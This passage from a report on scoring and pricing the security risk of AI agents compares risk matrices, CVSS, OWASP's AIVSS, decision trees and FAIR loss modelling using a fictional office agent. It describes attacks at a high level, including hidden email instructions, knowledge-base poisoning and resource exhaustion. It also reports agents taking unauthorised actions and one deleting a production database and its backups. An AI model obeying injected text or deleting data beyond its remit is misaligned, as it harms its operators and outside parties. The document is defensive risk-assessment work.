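Cox also argued that these categories are a poor basis for deciding where to spend money. For example, a safeguard that cut the chance of theft from 9% to 1% would save the company €72,000 a year on average, but the rating would be low both before and after.

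*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible in severity. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week and the second loses ten.

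A matrix can do worse than guessing when severe harms are rare and minor ones are common. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. Every medium-rated risk is then smaller, measured as severity times frequency, than every low-rated one. For example, a risk with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.40 gets a low rating because neither value is high, and its product is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.10 and frequency 0.65 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high, but its product is only 0.065.

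Severe harms are often less frequent because organisations work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether this pattern leads a risk matrix to rank risks in the wrong order, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix appeared to separate the lower risks from the higher ones correctly. The researchers found a reversal only after adding artificial data points generated from the pattern in the real ones. The test was limited because the real data contained no risks in the upper categories. The matrix also put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same low category.

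Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, defends matrices mainly as an aid to discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Krisper would replace them with numerical ranges and probabilities. The company could reasonably use a matrix in a meeting to separate obviously serious risks from trivial ones. It should estimate losses directly for risks near a boundary and when deciding how much to spend, even if the ranges are wide.

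### Turning words into numbers

Some assessors replace verbal ratings with numbers and multiply them. Zambare and colleagues did this for the network-monitoring agent they had built. They rated ten threats as low, medium or high for likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E), which is how easily an attacker could carry out the threat. They converted these ratings to 1, 2 and 3 and calculated each threat's risk score as R = P × I × E. The scores ranged from 9 to 27.

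The ratings are ordinal, so nothing makes 1, 2 and 3 the right numbers for them. Numbering them 1, 2 and 5 would preserve the same order, but it would change the ranking of the threats:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability | Published score | Score with 1, 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting the agent's computing resources | High | High | High | 27 | 125 |
| Corrupting the model's step-by-step reasoning | High | High | Medium | 18 | 50 |
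| Manipulating behaviour through inputs | High | Medium | Medium | 12 | 20 |
| Poisoning the knowledge base | High | High | Low | 9 | 25 |

Poisoning the knowledge base ranks below manipulating the agent through its inputs with the published numbers, but above it if the scores are 1, 2 and 5 instead. Krisper points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on an ordinal scale, and that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" readily multiply numbers that stand for them.

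Likelihood and exploitability also overlap. Attackers are more likely to try something easy, so multiplying by both ratings partly counts the same fact twice.

Zambare and colleagues tested two of their threats. They replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack to exhaust the agent's resources, and the time between the agent's updates rose from 7–8 seconds to more than 13 seconds. They also added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file to poison its knowledge base. The agent then recorded network traffic for much longer than necessary, which slowed its detection of real problems.

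The researchers described the poisoning as a low-effort, high-impact attack but had rated its exploitability low, which gave it a score of 9, tied for the lowest. A high rating would have raised the score to 27, tied with the top threat. The low rating might still be defensible, because the researchers edited the file themselves and an outsider would first have to get access to it. But the score means little until an assessor decides whether that rating is right, and the score alone doesn't show that the rating is open to dispute.

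### What CVSS rates

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Nagaraja and Bahsi used to score attack paths. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines a Base group of metrics for qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations.

Five of these measures concern how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists them as where the attacker must be (anywhere on a network, nearby, on the machine or physically present), how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user must take part. Another six cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with three for the vulnerable system and three for other systems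 the attack reaches. A calculator converts the assessor's choices into a score from 0 to 10. NIST gives the bands for version 4.0 as low (0.1–3.9), medium (4.0–6.9), high (7.0–8.9) and critical (9.0–10.0).

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Suppose the company runs two copies of the office agent, one with real contracts and one with dummy contracts for training staff. A flaw in their shared software has the same Base score in both, but an attacker who exploits it in the training copy gets nothing of value.

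CVSS also has Threat measures, which reflect whether attackers are using a flaw, and Environmental measures, which adjust the score to an organisation's circumstances. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, adding these moves the score from a general worst case towards an estimate of risk. The company could use them to score the training copy lower. But the result is still a number from 0 to 10, which doesn't show how many attacks to expect in a year or what they would cost.

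The Base score also does not include an attack's success rate, which limits its use for agents. A hidden instruction that works 8% of the time could therefore get the same score as one that works 80% of the time.

### Adding an uplift for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts CVSS scores for agents. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the project expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026. Huang announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

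OWASP argues that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary software flaw much worse. Its example is a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that lets an attacker send commands to a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts with the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

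uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the agent's ratings on ten characteristics, each scored 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0. The last column shows invented ratings for the office agent.

| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work or a sandbox | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1.0 |
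| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for finding information | Natural language directs plans and tools | 1.0 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules | Limited variation and strict safeguards | High variation and weak safeguards | 1.0 |
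| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on different roles as it works | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group of agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | None | Changes its own prompts or settings | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes or runs code | 0.0 |

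The office agent's factor sum is 5.5. The other two inputs can each take one of three values:

| Input | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw; 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed instructions exist; 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 for absent or ineffective safeguards; 0.83 for partial ones; 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated and can consistently enforce |

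The default threat multiplier is 0.97. OWASP sets it just below the value for active attacks because attackers can often reuse a published prompt injection unchanged, without writing any software. The default mitigation factor is 1.00, so an assessor has to demonstrate that safeguards work before lowering the score.

### One flaw in the office agent

Suppose a flaw in the office agent's harness, with a CVSS score of 6.0, lets hidden text from emails reach the model. Someone has demonstrated an attack, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The gap to 10 is 4.0, and the uplift is 4.0 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.13. Adding this to 6.0 gives a score of 8.13 before mitigation.

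| Safeguards | Calculation | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 8.13 × 1.00 | 8.1 | High |
| Partial | 8.13 × 0.83 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Strong | 8.13 × 0.67 | 5.4 | Medium |

Suppose the same agent has a less severe flaw, with a CVSS score of 3.0, the same factors and no mitigation. This score is further below 10, so the uplift is larger, at 7.0 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 3.73, and the AIVSS score is 6.7. The two flaws are 3.0 points apart in CVSS but only 1.4 points apart in AIVSS.

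With these factors and no mitigation, the formula simplifies to 5.335 + 0.4665 × CVSS, so the AIVSS scores of any two flaws in the agent differ by less than half as much as their CVSS scores. Even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would have an AIVSS score of 5.4. In an agent with the maximum factor sum of 10, the same flaw would score 9.7 and count as critical.

The CVSS scores in OWASP's ten examples run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. All ten assume no effective mitigation and a threat multiplier of 0.97, so other cases could score lower. But an organisation that left the mitigation factor at its default could find nearly everything on its list rated as urgent.

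Strong mitigation has the opposite effect. The score before mitigation cannot exceed 10, so strong safeguards limit the final score to 6.7, below the high band. The worst possible flaw with strong safeguards therefore gets the same score as the office agent's small flaw with none. That may be reasonable if the safeguards nearly always work, but the formula treats a safeguard that stops 90% of thefts the same as one that stops 99.9%.

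### Weak points in the arithmetic

The factor ratings are ordinal, like the labels in the network-monitoring study. Adding the ratings assumes that moving from no memory to session memory increases risk as much as moving from session memory to permanent memory. It also assumes that a step in memory matters as much as a step in autonomy.

The equal weights can make very different safeguards look alike. If a person had to approve every action, the office agent's autonomy rating would fall from 1.0 to 0.0, and its score for the first flaw would fall from 8.1 to 7.7. Removing its memory would lower the persistence rating from 1.0 to 0.0 and have the same effect on the score. But a fraudster can steal a contract without relying on the agent's stored notes, so approval would do much more to prevent the theft. OWASP lists the most influential factors for each type of risk (autonomy, tools and language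 for tool misuse, for example), but the formula gives them no extra weight.

An assessor could also count approval as a partial mitigation, which would lower the score again, from 7.7 to 6.4. The company should decide in advance whether to count a safeguard in the mitigation factor or in the other factors.

OWASP calls the 0.67 minimum for the mitigation factor a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. If the minimum rose even slightly, to 0.70, a flaw with strong safeguards could score 7.0 and reach the high band.

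Assessors can also disagree about the ratings. One might give the office agent 0.5 for tools because it has only two and no access to powerful systems, while another might give it 1.0 because it can email any address. The higher rating would raise the larger flaw's score from 8.1 to 8.3, which is still high, and the smaller flaw's from 6.7 to 7.1, moving it from medium to high.

One of OWASP's examples has the same problem. An attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP gave the assistant 1.0 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. But under OWASP's definitions, 1.0 is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or can write or run code, and 0.5 is for those that can change only their own prompts or settings. With 0.5, the AIVSS score would be 6.7,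 which is medium severity.

Version 0.8 explains the ratings in its examples, which helps assessors interpret the categories, but it includes no trial in which separate assessors score the same flaw.

### OWASP's caveats and the case for a common scale

OWASP warns that equal differences between AIVSS scores do not represent equal differences in harm. It tells organisations not to average scores across flaws, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This is sound advice, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, so each individual score already has the same problem.

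OWASP also says organisations should act on differences that cross a band boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2. Changing one factor by half a point can produce a difference of that size, so the company should have a second person check any score close to a boundary.

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, but OWASP cautions that scores from the two systems are not directly comparable. A manager could easily read a CVSS 7.1 and an AIVSS 7.1 on the same list as equivalent, so the list should name the system beside each score. OWASP also says that AIVSS scores depend on the assessor's judgement and are one of many inputs to risk management.

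When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. This makes sense for prompt injection, which developers can reduce but cannot yet eliminate, but less sense for an ordinary software bug, which a complete patch would remove regardless of the agent's autonomy.

OWASP's main argument for AIVSS is consistency. Without a common method, a company's developers, security staff and auditors may rank the same flaws differently and have no shared way to discuss why. AIVSS gives them a common list of questions, so they can trace a disagreement to a particular factor. They can also enter the scores in an existing risk register. Organisations can get these benefits even if the formula isn't exactly right, but only if they record the individual ratings, which OWASP makes optional. Readers can see from the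 ten ratings behind the office agent's 8.1 that it acts without approval and keeps a permanent memory, which they couldn't learn from the score alone.

### Decision trees

Another approach replaces the combined score with a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) takes this approach and lets different organisations use different trees. The supplier of the office agent's software might use its tree to decide how soon to release a fix, while the company uses its own to decide whether to restrict the agent in the meantime.

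A simple tree for the company might look like this (it is invented, not taken from SSVC):

- Could the flaw lead to a serious loss, such as the theft of contracts?
  - No: review it at the next quarterly check.
  - Yes: has anyone shown that the attack works?
    - No: repair it in the next planned update.
    - Yes: does a tested safeguard block it?
      - Yes: repair it in the next planned update.
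      - No: restrict the agent today.

The hidden email text could lead to the theft of contracts, the tester has shown that such attacks work, and no safeguard blocks them, so the company would restrict the agent today. Nobody has to decide how many points permanent memory is worth. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which answer to challenge. A harmless flaw also can't become urgent just because the agent has many capabilities, since it goes to the quarterly check after the first question.

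Decision trees have some of the same weaknesses as risk matrices, since a matrix is in effect a tree with two questions. The company would still have to draw a line between serious and minor losses, and two assessors could put the same flaw on different sides of it. The tree also doesn't rank flaws that lead to the same action, so a company with five flaws marked "restrict the agent today" would need another way to decide which to address first.

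OWASP is developing an SSVC approach for agents with industry and academic partners, and intends it to complement AIVSS rather than replace it. The trees would help organisations turn severity bands into decisions, but a disputed rating could still change what the company does. For example, if the first question in the tree were whether the AIVSS score is high, the smaller flaw in the office agent would wait for the quarterly check if it scored 6.7, but go on to the next question if it scored 7.1.

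## Estimating how often attacks succeed and what they cost

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates how many thefts the office agent's owner should expect in a year and what they would cost, neither of which is measured by a severity score of 8.1. FAIR defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) calls FAIR one of the most established quantitative methods for cyber risk, and notes that the usual risk assessment standards leave organisations to choose how to estimate frequency and magnitude from data.

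The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes FAIR as a pair of standards. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the terms, noting that "you can't measure what you haven't defined". *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* explains how to estimate the defined quantities.

### Frequency and magnitude

Loss event frequency is the number of times a kind of loss is likely to happen in a given period. It depends on how often someone attempts an attack (threat event frequency) and on the probability that an attempt causes a loss. FAIR calls this probability "vulnerability" or "susceptibility". "Susceptibility" is clearer, since most security writers use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness.

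An analyst without test results can estimate susceptibility by rating attackers' skill and safeguards' strength on the same percentile scale. If a safeguard resists the bottom 80% of attackers, an attacker at the 90th percentile should get through. This is hard to apply to agents because nobody has ranked the people who write prompt injections. The Open Group recommends using the simplest breakdown the data support, so a company that has tested its agent can use its test results instead.

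Loss magnitude is the cost of each event. Primary losses, such as the cost of investigating, come directly from the event. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions to it, such as lawsuits, fines and customers leaving. Secondary losses don't always follow, so the analyst also estimates how likely they are.

The calculation for the fictional office agent looks like this. (All figures about the company are still invented. They are in dollars from here on because most published loss figures are.)

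| Quantity | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outside emails a year | 73,000 | Mail server's log |
| Share that are malicious | 1 in 10,000 | Security officer's judgement |
| Malicious emails a year | 7.3 | 73,000 ÷ 10,000 |
| Chance that one leads to a theft | 0.5% | Attack path through email |
| Thefts a year | 0.0365 | 7.3 × 0.005 |
| Cost of a theft | $400,000 | Estimate by the finance and legal departments |
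| Expected loss a year | $14,600 | 0.0365 × $400,000 |

The company expects about one theft every 27 years. It could not have estimated this from its own history. Even if it had run the agent for two years without a theft, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 a year at 95% confidence, for an expected loss of $600,000 a year.

The $400,000 is itself an average. Each theft costs $80,000 in investigation and lost working time. In 40% of cases, customers also make claims or leave, which costs another $800,000. The average is therefore $80,000 + 0.4 × $800,000, or $400,000, although any single theft costs either $80,000 or $880,000.

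FAIR also covers losses that no attacker causes. The Open Group lists errors, failures and natural events alongside malicious acts, and advises analysts to keep different kinds of loss in separate scenarios. The company would therefore make a second calculation for cases where the agent attaches the wrong contract without being attacked. The frequency of these errors is easier to estimate, because the company can check a sample of the agent's replies without having to guess what fraudsters will do.

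### Which measurement would help most

The security officer is unsure about three of the inputs. The table below varies them one at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Uncertain input | Plausible range | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emails that are malicious | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1,460 to $146,000 |
| Cost of a theft | $100,000 to $1 million | $3,650 to $36,500 |
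| Chance that a malicious email succeeds | 0.25% to 1% | $7,300 to $29,200 |

The malicious share matters most because the officer knows it only to within a factor of 100. Even a perfect attack test would not narrow that range, though the company might be tempted to pay for more tests because it already has a tester.

Reading a random sample of emails would not help much either. If 1 in 10,000 emails is malicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain no malicious ones about 90% of the time. Running a detector over all the mail and having someone check what it flags would work better. With the detector from the earlier example, that person would check only about two emails a day.

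That detector catches 90% of malicious emails. Suppose the checker confirms seven in a year. Allowing for chance and for emails the detector missed, the underlying rate is probably between 3.7 and 14.6 a year (a 90% interval). The expected loss is then between about $7,300 and $29,200. The top of the range is now four times the bottom, down from 100 times. If the company were considering a $40,000 safeguard, this information would be valuable because it could settle whether the average saving justified the price.

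The new range assumes that the detector catches 90%, but it may catch a smaller share of disguised instructions. The count also covers only last year's fraudsters, and more may try once they learn that the company uses an agent.

### Rare large losses

The expected loss of $14,600 a year is a long-run average rather than a regular running cost, and no single theft would cost the company that amount. On these figures, the company loses nothing in about 96% of years and $880,000 or more in about 1.4%. The Open Group describes this as the usual pattern for information systems, with many small losses and a remote chance of a very large one.

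Using the middle value of each input can also understate the average loss. Suppose the officer thinks the malicious share is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The three expected losses are $1,460, $14,600 and $146,000, and their average is about $54,000. This is almost four times the result from the middle value, because the high case raises the average much more than the low case lowers it.

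FAIR analysts deal with both problems by simulation. The usual method, called Monte Carlo simulation, uses random draws to produce thousands of possible years. For the office agent, each simulated year has four steps:

1. Pick one of the three malicious shares at random.
2. Draw the number of thefts from the distribution that this share implies.
3. For each theft, draw whether customers react, with a 40% chance.
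4. Add up the costs.

With the chance of success fixed at 0.5%, 10,000 simulated years would come out roughly as follows:

| Loss in the year | Number of years |
|---|---|
| None | 8,850 |
| $80,000, or occasionally a multiple of it | 640 |
| $880,000 or more | 510 |

About 450 of the 510 worst years come from the highest malicious share, which is another reason to measure it.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends two measures for such results. Value at risk is the amount that a year's losses will not exceed at a chosen level of confidence. For the office agent it is $80,000 at 90% confidence but $880,000 at 95%, so either figure alone could mislead a manager. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, which is about $960,000 for the worst 5% of the simulated years. A large company could absorb that loss,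 but it might force a small one to close, and an average over many years is of little use to a company that closes early.

In practice, analysts normally use continuous ranges instead of three separate values. They give a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for each input, then choose a distribution that fits what is known. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025), which proposes putting AI risks into a FAIR model, illustrates this with a minimum of one threat event, a maximum of ten and a most likely value of five.

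Simulating more years reduces random variation in the estimates but adds no evidence about real attacks. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations calibrated against the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The mean annual loss was $92.58 million and the 95th percentile was $122.03 million. Reporting losses to the nearest $10,000 seems very precise for a model calibrated against one incident. The 95th percentile is only about a third higher than the mean, which leaves little room for the rare extreme losses that The Open Group expects.

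FAIR's standard assumption that inputs are independent can also understate the risk of extreme losses. If thefts come in batches, a disastrous year is more likely than the simulation suggests.

### Putting a price on safeguards

The Open Group sorts safeguards by the part of the calculation they change. These invented examples start from the original $14,600:

| Kind of safeguard | Example | Effect | New expected loss |
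|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The agent reads mail only from known addresses | Malicious emails fall from 7.3 to 1.46 a year | $2,920 |
| Deterrent | The company publicises that its agent can no longer see prices | Fraudsters make half as many attempts | $7,300 |
| Vulnerability | The email tool restricts attachments | The chance of success falls from 0.5% to 0.05% | $1,460 |
| Responsive | Staff warn affected customers within a day | The chance of claims falls from 40% to 20% | $8,760 |

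The responsive safeguard doesn't prevent any thefts, so an attack success rate would not reflect its benefit. But the comparison is only as reliable as the estimated effects, and it is easy to make a safeguard look more cost-effective than it is.

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* describes a hypothetical company whose agent checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The institute, which promotes the method, assumes that 0.5% of the checks go wrong and produce a threatening or defamatory email. It estimates the direct cost at $50,000 to $250,000 per incident and the yearly loss at $6–12 million. After spending $80,000 on safeguards, including human approval of each email, the company would expect to lose less than $50,000 a year, a return of nearly 150 times its investment.

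The institute gives 2.5 bad emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day, or about 900 a year. If each one cost at least $50,000, the yearly loss would be over $45 million. Even 2.5 a week would cost between $6.5 million and $32.5 million a year at the stated losses per email. These totals are probably too high because most bad emails would never lead to a lawsuit, so the calculation also needs the share that do. The 150-fold return is also based on the top of the loss range and on the approver almost never missing a bad email.

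FAIR did make these errors easy to find, because readers can multiply 500 by 0.5% themselves but couldn't have checked a rating of "critical" in the same way.

### Incident counts without denominators

Ideally, the company would replace the officer's guesses with data from other organisations. That requires a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of agents, tasks or attempts. Most published evidence gives only the number of incidents.

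| Evidence | Who is counted | What counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' disclosures | A few large AI developers | Unauthorised actions in training or testing that the developer found and disclosed | The number of training and test runs |
| Public incident databases | Victims whose cases somebody reported | Whatever the database's editors accept | The number of agents that ran without a reported incident |
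| Surveys of firms | Firms that answered | Whatever the respondent regarded as an incident | The number of agents, tasks and attempted attacks at each firm |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders who claimed | Losses that the policy covers | The number of agents at each insured firm |

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The author's own tally is over 80. Some cases affected other companies or government websites. The total depends heavily on who is counting, and neither number can be turned into a rate without knowing how many runs the developers carried out.

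These cases are also a poor guide to the office agent because they happened while developers were training or testing their models, often under conditions that no ordinary company would create. Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. TechRadar reports that guidance published in mid-October by NIST and two other US agencies treats an action caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model as instructed. Such actions, including the theft of contracts by email, would therefore not count as what the guidance calls control incidents.

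Recent totals are probably too low because incidents can take months to be discovered or reported. One developer took 72 days to notice a false report that its model had sent to the police, and another notified a government 84 days after a breach. Victims may also have lost the evidence by the time they discover an incident, since TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs.

Public reports also describe harm that agents caused without an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. A case like this shows that such a loss can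 happen and which permission made it possible, but not how often it happens.

Surveys usually report incident rates per firm, not per agent. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that IT Brew cites, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to consequences such as data exposure, disruption or financial loss. That would imply a rate of 65% per agent if each firm ran one agent, but only about 1% if each ran 100 agents that failed independently. The office agent's owner can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

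Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports two more figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents. The first is from a survey by the accounting firm EY, in which 64% of companies with a turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. AI failures include much more than agent security incidents, and these companies are much bigger than the office agent's owner. The second is that 80% of organisations reported risky agent behaviour, such as unauthorised access, which does not necessarily cause a loss. Only 21% of executives reported complete visibility of what their agents could access and do, so many firms may have missed incidents.

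The missing counts are an old problem in cybersecurity. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* observes that cybersecurity policy rarely specifies basic measures such as how many incidents occur, how much damage they do, and whom they harm.

### What loss data could support before agents

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, reviewed empirical studies of cyber losses from before agents were in wide use. They concluded that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses were exceptional. Stock markets were reacting less severely to incidents over time. Researchers disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent, even with many more years of records than anyone has for agents.

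They also found that simple comparisons gave absurd results: firms that spent more on security or installed more updates appeared to suffer more break-ins. An invented example shows how this can happen. Companies with valuable data each face 100 attacks a year and spend heavily on security, so only 1% of attacks succeed, which gives one break-in a year. Companies with little worth stealing each face five attacks a year and spend almost nothing, so 5% succeed, which gives one break-in every four years. The heavy spenders have four times as many break-ins, even though each attack on them is one-fifth as likely to succeed.

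When studies accounted for the threats firms faced and how exposed they were, better security helped explain which firms attackers compromised, especially if the researchers used several indicators of security. Researchers studying AI agents would need the same information, so a survey should ask how many outside messages a firm's agents read, what the agents can access, and whether anything went wrong.

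Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations that manage agents with technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He thinks the field is too young for such studies. He said early adopters of specific standards report faster procurement and easier audits. A firm could gain both benefits and still suffer as many thefts as before.

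### How insurers deal with thin data

Insurers have a strong reason to estimate losses well, because they lose money if they set premiums too low. They also know how many policies they have sold, which gives them a denominator that incident databases lack. But *What do we know about cyber risk and cyber risk insurance?*, a review of 209 papers, found immense difficulties in insuring cyber risk, mainly because of a lack of data and modelling. Insurers have often relied on expert opinion instead.

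*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* notes that many prediction models use what an outsider can observe about an organisation. An outsider can't see whether a firm's AI agent is allowed to send email without approval, so such a model could give two firms the same prediction even if their agents are very different.

Losses that hit many clients at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use the same agent as the fictional company, each with an expected loss of $14,600 a year. The insurer should expect 36 or 37 thefts a year, costing $14.6 million. If the thefts are independent, there will seldom be more than 50 in a year, so the insurer can plan for them. If instead all 1,000 companies suffered a theft at once, about every 27 years, the average annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would owe $400 million in a single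 year.

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) divides cyber risks into idiosyncratic, systematic and systemic. A careless setting that affects only one company is an idiosyncratic risk. A flaw in a model that 1,000 companies share is systematic. An injection that spreads from one company's email assistant to another's would be systemic, because the loss depends on how the companies are connected. Established actuarial and financial methods suit the first two kinds fairly well, although pricing a systematic risk has to allow for losses that occur together. Systemic risks need models of the network and of how attackers and defenders respond to each other. A handful of suppliers provide most of the leading AI models, so an insurer would be unwise to price agent risks as if each client's losses were independent.

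### Estimates from experts

When analysts have little loss history, they can use expert judgement, as *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) suggests for new AI threats. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so The Open Group recommends training them in calibration, so that the true value falls within their 90% ranges about 90% of the time.

One exercise from Douglas Hubbard uses an imaginary bet. The security officer chooses between winning $1,000 if the true malicious share lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An officer who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range can narrow it.

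*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines expert judgement with test results. It breaks a harmful scenario into parts, such as the chance that each necessary tactic works and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each part would change if an AI system reached a certain score on a benchmark or another indicator. A simulation draws values from every expert's range of estimates, so the final result reflects their disagreement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also uses expert judgement to turn benchmark results into risk estimates.

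*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It also runs the process with language models instead of experts and compares the two sets of estimates.

These models are about people who use AI to attack others, so their numbers don't apply to an agent that a fraudster hijacks. The company could still use the same procedure. It could tell several experts that 8% of the tester's emails hijacked the agent, then ask how many of 1,000 real malicious emails would lead to a theft. If three experts said 2, 5 and 20, the simulation should use all three answers, because the company needs to know how much they disagree.

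Calibration training uses questions with known answers, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting what fraudsters will do to a new kind of software. Experts may also agree only because they have read the same few incident reports. The company can still record each forecast and score it later. It would learn faster from forecasts of attempted attacks, which happen several times a year, than from forecasts of thefts, which may not happen for decades.

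### Money as a common unit

Estimating risks in money lets a company compare very different ones, such as the theft of contracts, a factory fire and a late delivery, and add them up. It can also compare them with the price of an insurance policy. Managers make most other spending decisions in money too. A board can decide whether to spend $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $54,000, even if it would not know what to do with a severity score of 8.1.

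The drawback is that the result depends on whose losses the analyst counts. FAIR measures risk from the viewpoint of the primary stakeholder, usually the asset's owner. The Open Group requires analysts to estimate secondary losses, which arise when other people react to an incident, as losses to that stakeholder, and to leave out the harm to those people. If thieves use a customer's details for fraud, the harm to the customer counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

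Suppose each theft from the office agent costs the company's customers $2 million because competitors learn what they pay. At 0.0365 thefts a year, the customers' expected loss is $73,000 a year, five times the company's own $14,600. A safeguard that stops every theft for $40,000 a year would cost the company more than it saves the company, but it would also save the customers $73,000 a year.

Agents have already harmed outsiders. TechRadar estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed by developers reached an outside party, and none of the listed victims was training or evaluating the agent involved. A developer estimating only its own losses would have left out the damage to these victims, unless they or a regulator later made it pay.

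*Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) credits FAIR with expressing risk as a range of possibilities, but objects more broadly that the method deals only with financial losses. Some other harms, such as distress or a loss of trust in a public service, have no obvious price. An analyst can invent one, but people who disagree about the price will then appear to disagree about the risk.

FAIR also counts a loss only once somebody has observed it. If the office agent leaked contracts and nobody noticed, the company would record no loss event, even if a competitor was using the leaked prices to take its customers.

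The company can correct part of this by repeating the calculation with its customers as the primary stakeholder, then showing managers both results. For harms that it can't reasonably price, it can report how many people would be affected and how, and set a limit that it won't exceed, however much money that would save.

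## Using risk estimates to approve releases and actions

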